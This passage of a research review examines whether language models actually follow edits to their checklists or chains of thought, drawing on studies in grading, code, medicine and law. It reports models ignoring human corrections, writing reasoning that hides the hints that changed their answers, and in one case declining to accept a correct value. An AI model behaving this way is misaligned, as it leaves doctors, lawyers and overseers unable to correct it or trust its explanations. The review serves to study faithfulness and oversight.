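| Qwen3-235B | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.45 → 0.12 | 0.74 → 0.16 |

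On chemistry grading, larger models generally followed edits better. On code, Qwen3-235B was the most self-consistent of the four models and the least likely to follow an edit. On fact-checking, the two larger models also followed edits less well than the two smaller ones.

This is probably because a model can ignore the structure more easily when it can solve the task without it. When Somov and colleagues tested eleven of the models with no intermediate structure, the models on average judged 82% of the AVeriTeC claims correctly but gave the right chemistry grade only 27% of the time. A model can reach a verdict without the structure if it has already learned whether the claim is true, but a grade depends on a marking scheme that the model can't guess. Qwen3-235B was also the most accurate model on CRUXEval, so it could usually run the code without the trace.

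If this explanation is right, it is a concern for medicine, because a model that is good at diagnosing patients directly from their notes may be the most likely to ignore a corrected checklist.

The evidence from code is stronger than the evidence from AVeriTeC. When Qwen3-235B filled in the AVeriTeC checklists, only 40% of its verdicts were right, which is poor for a choice between two verdicts and suggests that the model had trouble with something basic, such as the output format. Also, the average AVeriTeC gap for eight of the models was 48 points in an earlier version of the paper but is 20 in the current one. In the earlier version, Qwen-3 1.7B had about as large a gap as Qwen-3 8B. The size of the AVeriTeC gap, and how it changes with model size, therefore seem to depend a lot on details of the set-up.

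### Are models harder to correct than to mislead?

For each model, Somov and colleagues plotted how often it followed corrections against how often it followed counterfactual edits. Most models followed counterfactual edits more often. The difference was clearest on chemistry grading and smallest on AVeriTeC, while results on TabFact were mixed. Falcon models followed counterfactual edits more often on every benchmark for which the paper discusses this comparison.

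Models that follow counterfactual edits more readily than corrections are a problem for doctors and lawyers, because corrections are the edits they make. Counterfactual edits are mainly a research tool. The result is also surprising, because a correction makes the checklist agree with the input. A model that uses both should follow a correction more readily than an edit that contradicts the input.

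*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in models that revise their answers after seeing their peers' answers. In both studies, though, the two groups contain different cases. A model can only receive a correction on a case it first got wrong, and those cases are probably harder.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model grades 60 easy answers and 40 hard ones. It fills in the checklist correctly for 50 of the easy answers and 10 of the hard ones. It then follows 90% of edits on easy answers and 50% of edits on hard ones, whether or not the edits are true.

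- The 60 correct checklists receive counterfactual edits. The model follows 45 of the 50 on easy answers and 5 of the 10 on hard ones, which is 50 out of 60, or 83%.
- The 40 wrong checklists receive corrections. The model follows 9 of the 10 on easy answers and 15 of the 30 on hard ones, which is 24 out of 40, or 60%.

The model appears to be 23 points worse at following corrections, even though the truth of the edit made no difference to it.

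The published averages aren't enough to determine how much of the real imbalance comes from this, but for some models they give a minimum for how often the model followed corrections. Qwen-3 32B gave the right chemistry grade in 40% of cases, and its grade didn't fit its own checklist in 15%. A correct checklist leads to the right grade if the grade fits the checklist, so at most 55% of its checklists were correct and at least 45% received corrections. After the edits, 86% of its grades fitted the edited checklist. Counterfactual edits can account for at most 55 of those 86 percentage points, so at least 31 must come from corrections. The model therefore followed at least about two-thirds of the corrections.

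The model therefore responds well to correction. Smaller models did much worse on the same task, and Llama-3.1 8B followed only 28% of edits of both kinds.

A fairer comparison would apply both kinds of edit to the same cases. Researchers could take an answer the model graded wrongly, insert the reference checklist and record the new grade, then repeat the test with a checklist containing a different mistake. If the model followed both equally often, the imbalance would have come from the choice of cases. Until someone does this, the imbalance is a reason to test corrections separately, but it is weak evidence that models follow a checklist less often because it is correct.

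### When ignoring an edit is reasonable

In the first chemistry example, the student had explained the relationship that the edited checklist listed as missing, and the model had the student's answer in its context. A human assistant given that checklist might reasonably question it, or give the answer a 7 anyway.

Developers may even want models to behave this way. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) examined how models respond to corrections, including misleading ones. When the researchers gave two frontier models the original source and then confidently stated a wrong value, both models rejected that value on every trial. A doctor would presumably want this if a colleague had entered the wrong dose.

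This objection applies to counterfactual edits, but it does little to justify ignoring corrections, which the input supports. The models also probably don't usually recognise that someone has altered their work. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that recent models had only a slight ability to detect edits to their reasoning and struggled to say what had changed. They did about as well on other models' reasoning as on their own. Somov and colleagues told the models that someone might have edited the checklist and that they should trust it over the input, but this made little difference.

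Another objection is that some failures are due to arithmetic mistakes rather than the model bypassing the checklist. The gap partly controls for this, because it counts only cases in which the model's first decision fitted its first checklist, and an edited checklist is no longer than the original. But a model that can't count reliably may still pass the first check by judging the answer as a whole and then writing a checklist to match, so that its counting errors appear only after the edit. Having ordinary code do the counting closed most of the gap, but it also prevents the model from deciding from the input, so this result doesn't show that arithmetic was the whole problem.

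The distinction may not matter much at first to a doctor using the system, because her correction produced the wrong result either way. It matters to the developer, because bad arithmetic is easier to fix than a model that bypasses the checklist.

The choice of models and tasks limits the findings more seriously. All twelve models were open-weight, most were small, and the researchers turned off the reasoning mode of the Qwen 3 models, which lets them think at length before answering. Current commercial models are much more capable and would presumably make fewer counting errors, but the results on code suggest that greater ability could also make bypass more common. None of the four benchmarks was medical or legal. A clinical checklist resembles RiceChem in its rule and AVeriTeC in how much a model may already know, so neither benchmark alone is a good guide.

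### Editing the reasoning of models that can respond

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. When someone edits that chain partway through, the model can keep reasoning and may notice a problem. Several studies from 2026 test how models respond to such edits. Most of the studies insert errors, so their edits are closer to counterfactual edits than to corrections.

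In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata tested nine open-weight reasoning models on problems in mathematics, science and logic. They cut each model's chain of thought at one of five points, changed the last step or added a new one, and let the model continue. They did this eight times for each edit and counted the model as robust if it reached the right answer at least five times. Nearly all the models recovered from nearly all the edits, and larger models recovered more reliably than the smallest. The two strongest stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps in a row.

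One problem asks for a two-digit number N. Putting a 5 in front of N gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than 9N, so 500 + N = 9N − 12 and N is 64. The researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem's wording.

The model reacted similarly to a correct step. When the researchers inserted another model's observation that the new number equals 500 plus the original, the first model again wrote "Wait". It tried the number 23, got 523, and accepted the step.

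Von Recum and colleagues found that such expressions of doubt rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. In an unedited chain, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. Paraphrasing the reasoning so far removed much of the doubt without changing the content, and it reduced accuracy more consistently than planted errors did. So if software tidies up a model's reasoning before showing it to a lawyer for editing, and the model continues from the tidied version, the model may check its later steps less carefully.

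These models had a considerable advantage, though, because von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved. A model could recover by returning to a solution it could work out on its own.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) planted larger errors. They wrote a whole flawed argument for a wrong answer, placed it at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. Their benchmark has 7,186 such arguments across seven tasks, and they tested twelve open-weight reasoning models.

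They count a model as faithful on a question if it meets three conditions:

- Its original reasoning and answer agree.
- After the flawed argument, its new reasoning and answer follow on from that argument, or it openly identifies the flaw before departing from it.
- Its reasoning or its answer ends up different from the original.

By this standard, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. Many of these involved *silent corrections* and similar breaks, in which the model departs from the flawed argument without explaining why. Qwen3-32B's original reasoning and answers agreed 99% of the time, but the model met all three conditions on only 73% of questions. As with Somov and colleagues' checklists, agreement before an edit poorly predicted what happened after it.

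A model that points out the flaw and goes back to its original reasoning and answer fails the third condition and is counted as unfaithful, though most users would welcome that response. Some "unfaithful" outputs are therefore successful recoveries, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better model.

The models met the conditions on 70% of multiple-choice law questions, where their reasoning and answers usually changed together, but on only 28% of mathematics questions and 24% of coding questions. This fits the results from Somov and colleagues' code benchmark. A planted argument is more likely to sway a model when several positions are defensible than when the model can check the answer for itself.

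Training also seems to affect faithfulness. Han and colleagues compared versions of two small models that differed mainly in their later training. Adding reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers lowered the faithful share from 60% to 46% in one model and from 61% to 51% in the other. A reward for correct answers is the same whether or not the answer depends on the written steps.

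### Edits that the model does not undo

Reasoning models don't always recover from a false belief, even when warned about it. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) gave models a false belief about the topic they had been asked to write about, then tried to correct it with warnings. After a warning, 3–4% of outputs dropped the false topic and used only the true one, compared with none without a warning. Warnings that named the true topic worked no better than vague ones.

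The models in von Recum and colleagues' study could detect a planted error by comparing it with the mathematics problem. A false belief about the request itself may be harder to reject. The result also suggests that someone correcting a checklist may achieve much less by adding a comment ("the surgery item is wrong") than by changing the item.

Even changing the item may not be enough if other text still depends on it. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested AI agents that had to decide whether to move a file. The researchers reversed the statement in the agents' reasoning about whether the file was locked and left the rest in place. Across two small models, this changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair of cases. For locked files, the edit did make moving the file more likely, but only about a quarter as much as replacing the whole reasoning did. The agents seem to have relied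 on the conclusions and plans that came after the edited statement.

If a doctor changes "surgery in the last four weeks" to false in a free-form chain of thought but leaves a later sentence saying "so the score is 4.5", she gives the model conflicting instructions. A checklist avoids this problem because there is no further reasoning between its items and the decision. With a free-form chain, she should delete everything after the corrected step and let the model write it again. *Deep Interaction* (2026) proposes a similar method, in which a person edits the chain of thought and the model continues reasoning from the corrected version. Ideally the model would pause after each step for approval, but current models don't support this directly.

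*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) comes closest to testing a real correction on commercial models. The researchers used a user's comments to pressure models into giving wrong answers to questions about images. They then replaced the reasoning each model had written under pressure with its own earlier, correct reasoning. The user's comments stayed in place, and the models wrote only a final answer. On MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems, this restored the right answer in 79.2% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.2 recovered almost every time, while GPT-5.4 Mini recovered about half the time. The method worked much less well on questions about pathology images, where the mistakes came more from how the models described the image and from deference to the user.

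This is encouraging, but these corrections were easier to follow than a doctor's would be. Each one replaced the entire chain with reasoning that the model had written itself and that had already led it to the right answer. A doctor usually changes one item that the model couldn't get right.

The difficulty of the task probably also affects how much the chain influences the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) corrupts one step of a correct chain and sorts the results into silent bypass, self-correction and error propagation. It concludes that difficulty has this effect, which fits Cox and colleagues' results on logical deduction.

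Asking a model whether it used a correction is unlikely to show whether it did. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of three open-weight models on 50 questions, with 100 answers per question in each condition. The hints changed the answers, but the models' responses generally did not acknowledge them. A lawyer who wants to know whether an edit changed the decision has to compare the decisions made before and after the edit.

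### What recovery means for a human's correction

In medicine and law, a model's robustness to planted errors is useful against accidental ones. For example, if software copies the wrong blood pressure into a model's reasoning, a model that checks the notes and corrects the figure is safer than one that doesn't.

A model's habit of returning to its own answer can be a problem when a doctor corrects a checklist, because that answer is then usually wrong. The robustness tests counted the return as success, so a model that is 99% robust in von Recum and colleagues' test could be very good or very bad at accepting corrections.

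The outcome probably depends on what the model checks the edit against. For the patient who had a hip operation six weeks ago, if the notes give the date, a model that questions the doctor's correction can count the weeks and agree with the doctor, much as the model in the mathematics example tried the number 23 and accepted the inserted step. Questioning the correction then does no harm, and it gives the doctor some protection if the mistake is hers.

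But suppose the notes date the operation to two weeks ago, and the doctor corrects the checklist item because the patient has just said that this is wrong. The model checks the notes, finds the wrong date and may change the item back. The frontier models in *Reclaim Evaluation* rejected a false value because the source contradicted it, and they might also reject a true value if the source were wrong. One of them, Opus, accepted a correct value given as an instruction in only 22% of trials and declined to answer in the rest, even though no source contradicted the value.

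A doctor in this position should correct the date in the notes as well as the item on the checklist. Changing both the notes (X) and the checklist (M) no longer tests whether the model follows the checklist, but it removes the evidence that would otherwise lead the model to contradict her correction.

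## Whether written reasoning drives medical answers

Most of the editing experiments so far used chemistry, code or mathematics, where changing a step usually implies a different answer. In medicine, the correct diagnosis can stay the same after one symptom is removed from a patient's notes, so an unchanged answer is hard to interpret. Two studies that cast doubt on whether written reasoning drives medical answers rely mainly on unchanged answers.

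### Blanking facts in exam questions

In the exam-question study by Afolabi and colleagues, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up to five reasoning steps per question, each with a phrase copied exactly from the question. Only about 10% of the blanked steps changed the answer. The paper describes the blanking as removing a reasoning step, but according to the prompts in its appendix, the researchers edited only the question. The model then answered again without seeing its earlier reasoning.

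The experiment changed X and let the model write a new M. It measures how often a model needs a particular phrase, not whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. A doctor can learn almost nothing from it about what would happen if she corrected a step.

One question describes a six-month-old boy with repeated infections, silver hair, and white blood cells containing large bubbles full of microbes. These findings point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, an inherited immune disorder. The researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentioned his hospital stays for bacterial infections. The hair and the blood cells, which are much more specific clues, also remained, so a good doctor would still give the same diagnosis.

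Afolabi and colleagues also found that blanking a phrase corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right ones wrong. They took this as likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning. But the two rates apply to very different numbers of questions.

| Model | Right answers out of 100 before blanking | Right answers damaged | Wrong answers repaired | Average accuracy after blanking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
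| ChatGPT-5 | 92 | 5% | 31% | 90% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86 | 11% | 14% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 | 9% | 22% | 84% |

ChatGPT-5 got only 8 answers wrong and 92 right. Blanking repaired 31% of the wrong answers, a gain of about 2.5, but damaged 5% of the right ones, a loss of about 4.6, for a net loss of about 2 answers. The net loss was larger for the other two models. (The paper's main text gives Claude's loss as 1 point, but its appendix gives 8, which fits the damage and repair rates.) Wrong answers are also more likely to have been uncertain, and almost any change in wording might flip an uncertain answer.

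### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Another experiment in the same study gives better evidence that written reasoning can omit what influenced an answer. The researchers added a line to each question, such as "Hint: the correct answer is option B", and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning before the answer.

When the hint was right, the models answered 99% to 100% of the questions correctly. When it was wrong, Claude chose the hinted option 80% of the time, ChatGPT 74% and Gemini 85%. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 91% to 26%. An automatic search for phrases such as "based on the hint" found no mention of the wrong hint in ChatGPT's or Gemini's reasoning. Claude mentioned it in 51 of 100 cases, but followed it just as often in the other 49.

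The search could have missed subtle acknowledgements of the hint, and the four-sentence limit left little room for them. Even so, a doctor reading ChatGPT's explanation for a wrong answer would have seen medical reasons and no sign of the hint that had changed the answer.

The reasoning may still have affected the answer. The hint may have led the model to write an argument for option B, and that argument may then have led it to choose B. If so, editing the reasoning might have changed the answer back, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. Testing this would require keeping the hint and replacing the reasoning.

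### Editing the reasoning and editing the question

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, with 14 models, four sets of medical exam questions and about 364,000 generated answers. Eleven models were open-weight, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The other three were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

The researchers made two kinds of edit. In the first, they changed the model's chain of thought, removed its final answer and let the model continue, with the original question still in its input. They cut the chain short, deleted a step, swapped neighbouring steps, shifted a number or inserted an irrelevant sentence. In the second, they changed the question and had the model start again. These edits included changing the patient's age or sex, reversing a severity ("mild" to "severe") and negating a finding ("reports" to "does not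 report").

Editing the chain left accuracy almost unchanged. The median change across the 14 models was about zero, and accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points in 11 of them.

After each edit to the question, Xu and colleagues checked whether the new reasoning mentioned the altered detail and whether the answer changed. The table covers 10,615 changes to age, sex, severity or negation. It includes only the 11 open-weight models because the researchers had not saved the other three models' reasoning.

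| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning mentions the new detail** | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| **Reasoning does not mention it** | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The study's main result, 72.9%, doesn't depend much on how the researchers detected a mention. Their original method searched the reasoning for the new word. When a language model judged the meaning of the reasoning, the figure was 74.3%. Two of the models wrote only about 21 words of reasoning, too few to mention much, but excluding them lowers the figure only to 68.5%.

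Xu and colleagues conclude that the visible reasoning is largely "decorative", meaning that it doesn't cause the final answer. They distinguish this from claiming that the reasoning is misleading, and accept that reasoning with no effect on the answer could still help a reader check it.

### From acute to chronic mountain sickness

One of their examples is a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, the headache and nausea that climbers get when they ascend too fast. The options are acetazolamide, dexamethasone, digoxin and diltiazem. Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide.

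The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different disease, in which people who have lived at high altitude for years make too many red blood cells. The model's new reasoning began by describing mountain sickness as "also known as acute mountain sickness", then discussed treatment for the acute form. The model again chose acetazolamide.

This is clearly bad reasoning, but the error is in the step from X to M. The model misread X, wrote an M about the wrong disease and gave a Y that fits that M. A system whose answer depends only on M would have done the same after the same misreading, and it should keep its answer whenever M misses a change in X. So neither this example nor the 72.9% can show that the written reasoning had no effect on the answer.

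The answer was still reasonable, because doctors have also used acetazolamide for chronic mountain sickness and it is the best of the four options. Without the options, a doctor might have advised the patient to move to a lower altitude, so the multiple-choice format hid a difference that would have mattered in a clinic.

In 16.6% of cases, the answer changed but the reasoning didn't mention the new detail. These cases, which make up 85% of all changed answers, are more suggestive of bypass. But instability may have caused many of the changes, since adding an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the patient's coffee drinking, changed 17% to 34% of answers in eight of the nine general and medical models, and 72% in Meditron-7B.

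### When the original answer is still right

Xu and colleagues asked two clinicians to review 197 of the edited questions. For 98.5% of them, neither said the right answer had clearly changed. A good doctor would give the same answer in most of these cases, so an unchanged answer can't count against the model.

That figure combines "unchanged" with "ambiguous". Both clinicians judged the answer definitely unchanged for only 60.4% of the questions. About a quarter of the sample consisted of irrelevant additions, which shouldn't affect the answer. One clinician considered 27% of the edited questions medically invalid, while the other considered 6% invalid. A fairer summary is that the edits rarely required a new answer but often made the question less clear.

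Because an unchanged answer proves little, Xu and colleagues also look for the new detail in the reasoning. But an explanation can reasonably leave out a detail that doesn't affect the answer. If a patient's age changes from 40 to 75 and the treatment stays the same, a short justification may not mention age.

The edits to the chain avoid this problem because they change M directly. Their weakness is that none was designed to make the reasoning support another answer. The irrelevant sentences included "recall that the order of operations applies here", which is no reason to change a diagnosis. The number edits could shift any number in the text, including step numbers.

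A shortened chain may also still contain the diagnosis. In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Moyondafoluwa and colleagues (2026) studied a model for maternal and child health that gave no usable answer in 94 of 434 cases, mostly because it reached its length limit. The unfinished reasoning already stated a diagnosis in 75 of those cases, and when the researchers made the model finish, it gave the same diagnosis in 67 of them. If something similar happened in Xu and colleagues' shortened chains, the model could have kept its answer because it followed the reasoning that was left.

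Because the model still has the question, it can also solve it again, as the models did with code and mathematics in the previous section. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this. A model could bypass a doctor's correction in the same way. But these edits don't show how often this happens, since a model that carefully followed a slightly damaged chain would usually give the same answer.

Accuracy can also stay stable while many answers change. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average effect of the chain edits on accuracy was zero, but deleting a step changed 15% of its answers, compared with 3% for inserting an irrelevant sentence. These results suggest that the content of the deleted steps sometimes mattered, and that the model gained about as many right answers as it lost.

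### What it means if reasoning lowers accuracy

Xu and colleagues' third piece of evidence is that asking for reasoning didn't improve accuracy. Across the nine general and medical open-weight models, it changed accuracy by a median of −0.4 points compared with answering directly.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, found a similar pattern with text closer to what hospitals handle. They tested 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from health records, case reports and online consultations. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the overall scores of 82 models, or 86.3%. The better models lost less, but even GPT-4o dropped by 3.5 points. Losses were larger when the reasoning was longer and smaller when it stayed close to the medical concepts in the text.

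These results are good evidence that the models often don't need written reasoning, but poor evidence that the reasoning has no effect. In Xu and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.1 points lower with reasoning, so asking for it must have changed at least 12% of the answers. Some of those changes may come from the different prompt, but reasoning can drive answers even when it makes them wrong.

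Reasoning can also help on cases designed to require it. Adewuyi and colleagues tested a model on 217 pairs of cases. The details of the two cases in each pair support different diagnoses, so the model had to identify what distinguishes them. It diagnosed both cases correctly in 116 pairs when it answered directly, and in 138 when it reasoned first and the researchers made it finish any incomplete answers. This result comes from one specialised model, but it suggests that exam questions understate how much reasoning matters for some diagnoses.

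### Steps that carry the same information

Redundancy is another reason why removing a step might not change an answer. Suppose a model diagnoses Chediak-Higashi syndrome whenever at least two of the boy's three findings (the infections, the hair and the blood cells) are present, and uses nothing else. Removing any one finding would leave the diagnosis the same, but removing any two would change it. In a test that removes one step at a time, none of the three steps would appear to matter, even though together they determine the answer.

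In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) object that removing a single step, as Afolabi and colleagues did, cannot show whether the step was unnecessary or repeated information found elsewhere. Afolabi and colleagues describe their 10% as a lower bound and recommend removing several steps at once. That takes more work, because five steps can be removed in 31 combinations instead of 5.

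Redundancy also affects how a doctor should interpret the system's response to a correction. If she changes one finding and two others still support the diagnosis, the answer should stay the same, much as the Wells score stayed above the cut-off for the patient with a swollen leg. She needs to know how much support remains to tell whether the system used her correction.

A map of how the steps depend on each other could help. Revalor, Rehman and Pal (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?*, had models write three to six steps and state which earlier steps each one relied on. A second model split the steps into single facts, and software turned these into a graph with arrows from each fact to those that depended on it. They did this for 20 chains of steps per question. The questions included 100 from MedQA, the exam set that Afolabi and colleagues also used.

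In one test, the researchers replaced a single step with a plausible but false version, kept the others fixed and checked whether the answer changed. They report how strongly answer changes correlated with the similarity of the 20 graphs, but not how often the answers changed. On MedQA, the correlation was −0.32 for Llama 3.1 8B, −0.23 for Phi-4 and −0.11 for a version of DeepSeek R1. When a model's graphs were more alike, altering a step was slightly less likely to change the answer.

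Revalor and colleagues read such negative correlations as a sign that models confidently repeat flawed shortcuts. Easy questions could produce the same pattern, since a model that can easily answer a question will tend to give the same explanation each time and won't need any particular step. The correlations are also weak, and the largest accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

Their edits left the concluding step in place, so the chain still contained the original answer after one of its premises became false. An experimenter could use the graph to fix this by altering a step, following the arrows to every step that depends on it, and having the model rewrite those too.

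### Edits that point to a different answer

*Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the test a doctor would want. The researchers asked two small medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, yes-or-no questions about X-rays and other scans. A separate language model then changed one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as the size of a mass, and recorded the answer that the edited reasoning implied. The analysis used only edits where this answer differed from the original.

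When the researchers inserted the edited text as if the model had just written it, LLaVA-Med gave the answer it implied in 73.5% of cases and MedGemma in 61.6%. Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning altered only 3.3% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 0.5% of MedGemma's, so the answers changed because of the clinical content. Both models had access to the scan throughout.

This is strong evidence against the idea that written medical reasoning never affects the answer, but the conditions made the edits more likely to work. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged 11 words. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged and the edited reasoning says it isn't, the model has little to do except repeat it. LLaVA-Med also answered only 57% of the yes-or-no questions correctly on its own, so it had little ability to work out the answer from the scan. MedGemma, which answered 81% correctly, followed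 fewer edits. With only two models, that could be a coincidence, but it fits the earlier results in which models that could solve a task without M were harder to correct.

The type of detail edited also mattered. Both models followed most edits about whether something was present, but LLaVA-Med followed only 17% of changes between left and right, and MedGemma 47%. These figures come from just 29 and 38 cases, respectively. They would still matter to a radiologist, because confusing left and right can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side.

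How the software delivers the edit can matter even more. When the researchers presented the same text as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med gave the implied answer in only 33.3% of cases. When they labelled it "Your own earlier finding" and left out an instruction to trust it, the model gave that answer in 16.0% of cases. For MedGemma, inserting the text directly made a much smaller difference. Developers who want corrections to work should therefore edit the reasoning itself and test that method, because results from one method may not apply to another.

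### What a test on patient records would need

Jiang and colleagues reviewed the tools for judging clinical reasoning in language models, including scoring rubrics designed for medical students. They say that, of six aspects of reasoning, the tools are weakest at covering faithfulness, which is whether the written explanation caused the answer. Graders can use a rubric to check whether an explanation is complete and correct, but they need an experiment to test whether it is faithful.

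The review found one clinical experiment of this kind, by Afolabi and colleagues. It missed two studies that appeared in the preceding months, one by Xu and colleagues and one by Bhowal and colleagues. Its main point still holds, because all three studies used short questions with fixed answers and none tested free-text conclusions drawn from a patient's record over time.

A test on records should begin with changes that require a different decision. *MedEinst*, a 2026 benchmark of paired cases, shows how small such a change can be. In one pair, the symptoms are identical, but the patient's history lists an earlier blood clot instead of an earlier collapsed lung. Clinicians would need to confirm that the new decision is right, ideally without seeing the model's answer.

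The test must also vary the record and the reasoning separately. The Wells patient scores 4.5 if her operation was two weeks ago and 3.0 if it was six weeks ago. Researchers could write both versions of her notes and of the reasoning, then have the model add only the recommendation, as in the checklist experiments.

| Operation date in the notes | Operation date in the reasoning | Recommendation if the model follows the reasoning | Recommendation if it follows the notes |
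|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks ago | 2 weeks ago | CT scan | CT scan |
| 2 weeks ago | 6 weeks ago | D-dimer test | CT scan |
| 6 weeks ago | 2 weeks ago | CT scan | D-dimer test |
| 6 weeks ago | 6 weeks ago | D-dimer test | D-dimer test |

Only the two middle rows can distinguish between the explanations. When Xu and colleagues changed a question, the model wrote new reasoning, so they couldn't control which row they were testing.

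Real records are difficult to edit. The date of an operation may appear in the surgeon's letter, the discharge summary and a later clinic note, and changing it in only one place makes the record contradict itself instead of describing a different patient. Later entries can also replace earlier ones, as when a scan rules out a suspected clot. According to Jiang and colleagues, no existing tool tests whether a model recognises this. Researchers should also spread their edits across the record. In MedAlign, an earlier benchmark, 55% of the instructions concerned the last quarter of the patient's timeline.

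*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) offers a partial model for this work. It tests software that decides whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. When the software rejects a patient, the researchers extract its stated reasons, rewrite the patient's chart so those reasons no longer apply, check the new chart and run the software on it. The tools that write and check the chart never see the original verdict, and clinicians audit the results. This tests whether the stated reasons were decisive, but because it changes the chart and not the reasoning, it can't show whether a doctor's edit to the reasoning would change the verdict.

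A full test would also need harmless rewordings, to measure how often answers change for no good reason, and edits to several steps at once, because some steps may be redundant. It should include records that the model first misread, because doctors would correct those. If the output is a written plan, clinicians would have to judge whether it changed in the right way. The two clinicians in Xu and colleagues' study often disagreed about much simpler questions, so a reliable test would probably need a larger panel and a standard agreed before editing begins.

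## Whether the cited law drives a legal verdict

Readers often take a correct citation in a legal explanation as a sign that the verdict follows from the cited rule. Researchers can test this by replacing the law, keeping the facts the same and checking whether the verdict changes. The right answer is often easier to establish than in the medical experiments, because court records and contracts show which laws or clauses apply.

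### Replacing the law and keeping the facts

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) ran this test on seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They told each model to reason step by step, name the law it relied on and end with a verdict.

In one example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without his consent. The model first decides whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. It then decides whether the same facts violated Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A typical model names Article 8 in the opening sentence of its first answer and finds a violation, then names Article 3 in its second answer and finds none. The verdicts should differ, because reading someone's letters invades his privacy but would not normally count as torture or inhuman treatment.

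Suppose the model had found a violation both times. Its explanation under Article 8 could be just as convincing and still cite the right article. But a lawyer who saw both verdicts would suspect that the model had reacted to the bad treatment without considering what each article covers.

The researchers used four benchmarks.

| Task | What they replaced | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a state violated a human rights article | Article 8 with Article 3 | 31.0–58.6% |
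| Decide whether a US Supreme Court opinion is mainly about a given area of law | Criminal procedure with economic activity | 30.0–76.7% |
| Decide whether a nondisclosure agreement contains an obligation | Notice of compelled disclosure with a ban on solicitation | 43.3–50.0% |
| Choose which of five holdings fits an excerpt from a US judgment | The name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0–21.7% |

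The models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of their responses. This was easy because the instructions required them to name an authority and the question usually contained the right one. Their verdicts changed much less consistently, and Sadhu and colleagues conclude that a correct citation doesn't reliably show whether the verdict depends on the cited law.

Larger or more specialised models did not clearly do better. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model changed 76.7% of its verdicts on the Supreme Court task, the highest figure in the study, but only 40.0% on the human rights task. A model trained for legal reasoning, which the researchers had to reconstruct from partial files, changed 70.0% and 33.3% of its verdicts, respectively.

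### When the verdict should stay the same

Even a perfect model would not change every verdict in this test. If the prison staff had never opened the letters, they would have violated neither article, and the model should answer "no violation" both times. In the first three tasks, "no" was the right answer to the original question in half of the cases, and it often remained right after the swap.

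In the contract test, the right answers to the two questions differed in only 12 of the 30 agreements, so a perfect model would have changed 40% of its verdicts. All six models that took this test changed more than that. Qwen3-8B changed eight of the 12 verdicts that should have changed and five of the 18 that should have stayed the same. Its total of 13 changes, or 43.3%, is close to the ideal 40%, but it made nine mistakes, missing four needed changes and making five unneeded ones.

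To deal with this problem, Sadhu and colleagues also looked only at cases where the two laws lead to different correct verdicts. A model that applies both laws correctly must change its verdict in these cases, so if the verdict stays the same, the model got at least one of the two wrong. They drew new samples of 30 such cases for the two court tasks and used the 12 agreements for the contract task. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed for the five models they tested on all three tasks.

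| Model | Human rights | Supreme Court | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.1% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.9% | 36.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3% | 51.7% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.4% | 46.7% | 63.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

This is better evidence than the overall percentages. Depending on the model and the task, between a third and almost four-fifths of the verdicts stayed the same when they should have changed.

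A model that considers both laws can still fail this test by misjudging one of them. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 80% of the time, and its mistakes on the two questions are unrelated. Its verdict changes when both answers are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of cases.

The same calculation, using Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the original questions, predicts that the model would change 64% of its verdicts on contracts, 72% on the Supreme Court task and 80% on human rights. It actually changed 66.7%, 33.3% and 48.1%. Ordinary mistakes could therefore explain the contract result, but on the court tasks the model seems to have repeated its first answer too often. The predictions are rough because the accuracy figures for the court tasks come from different samples and the second question may be harder than the first.

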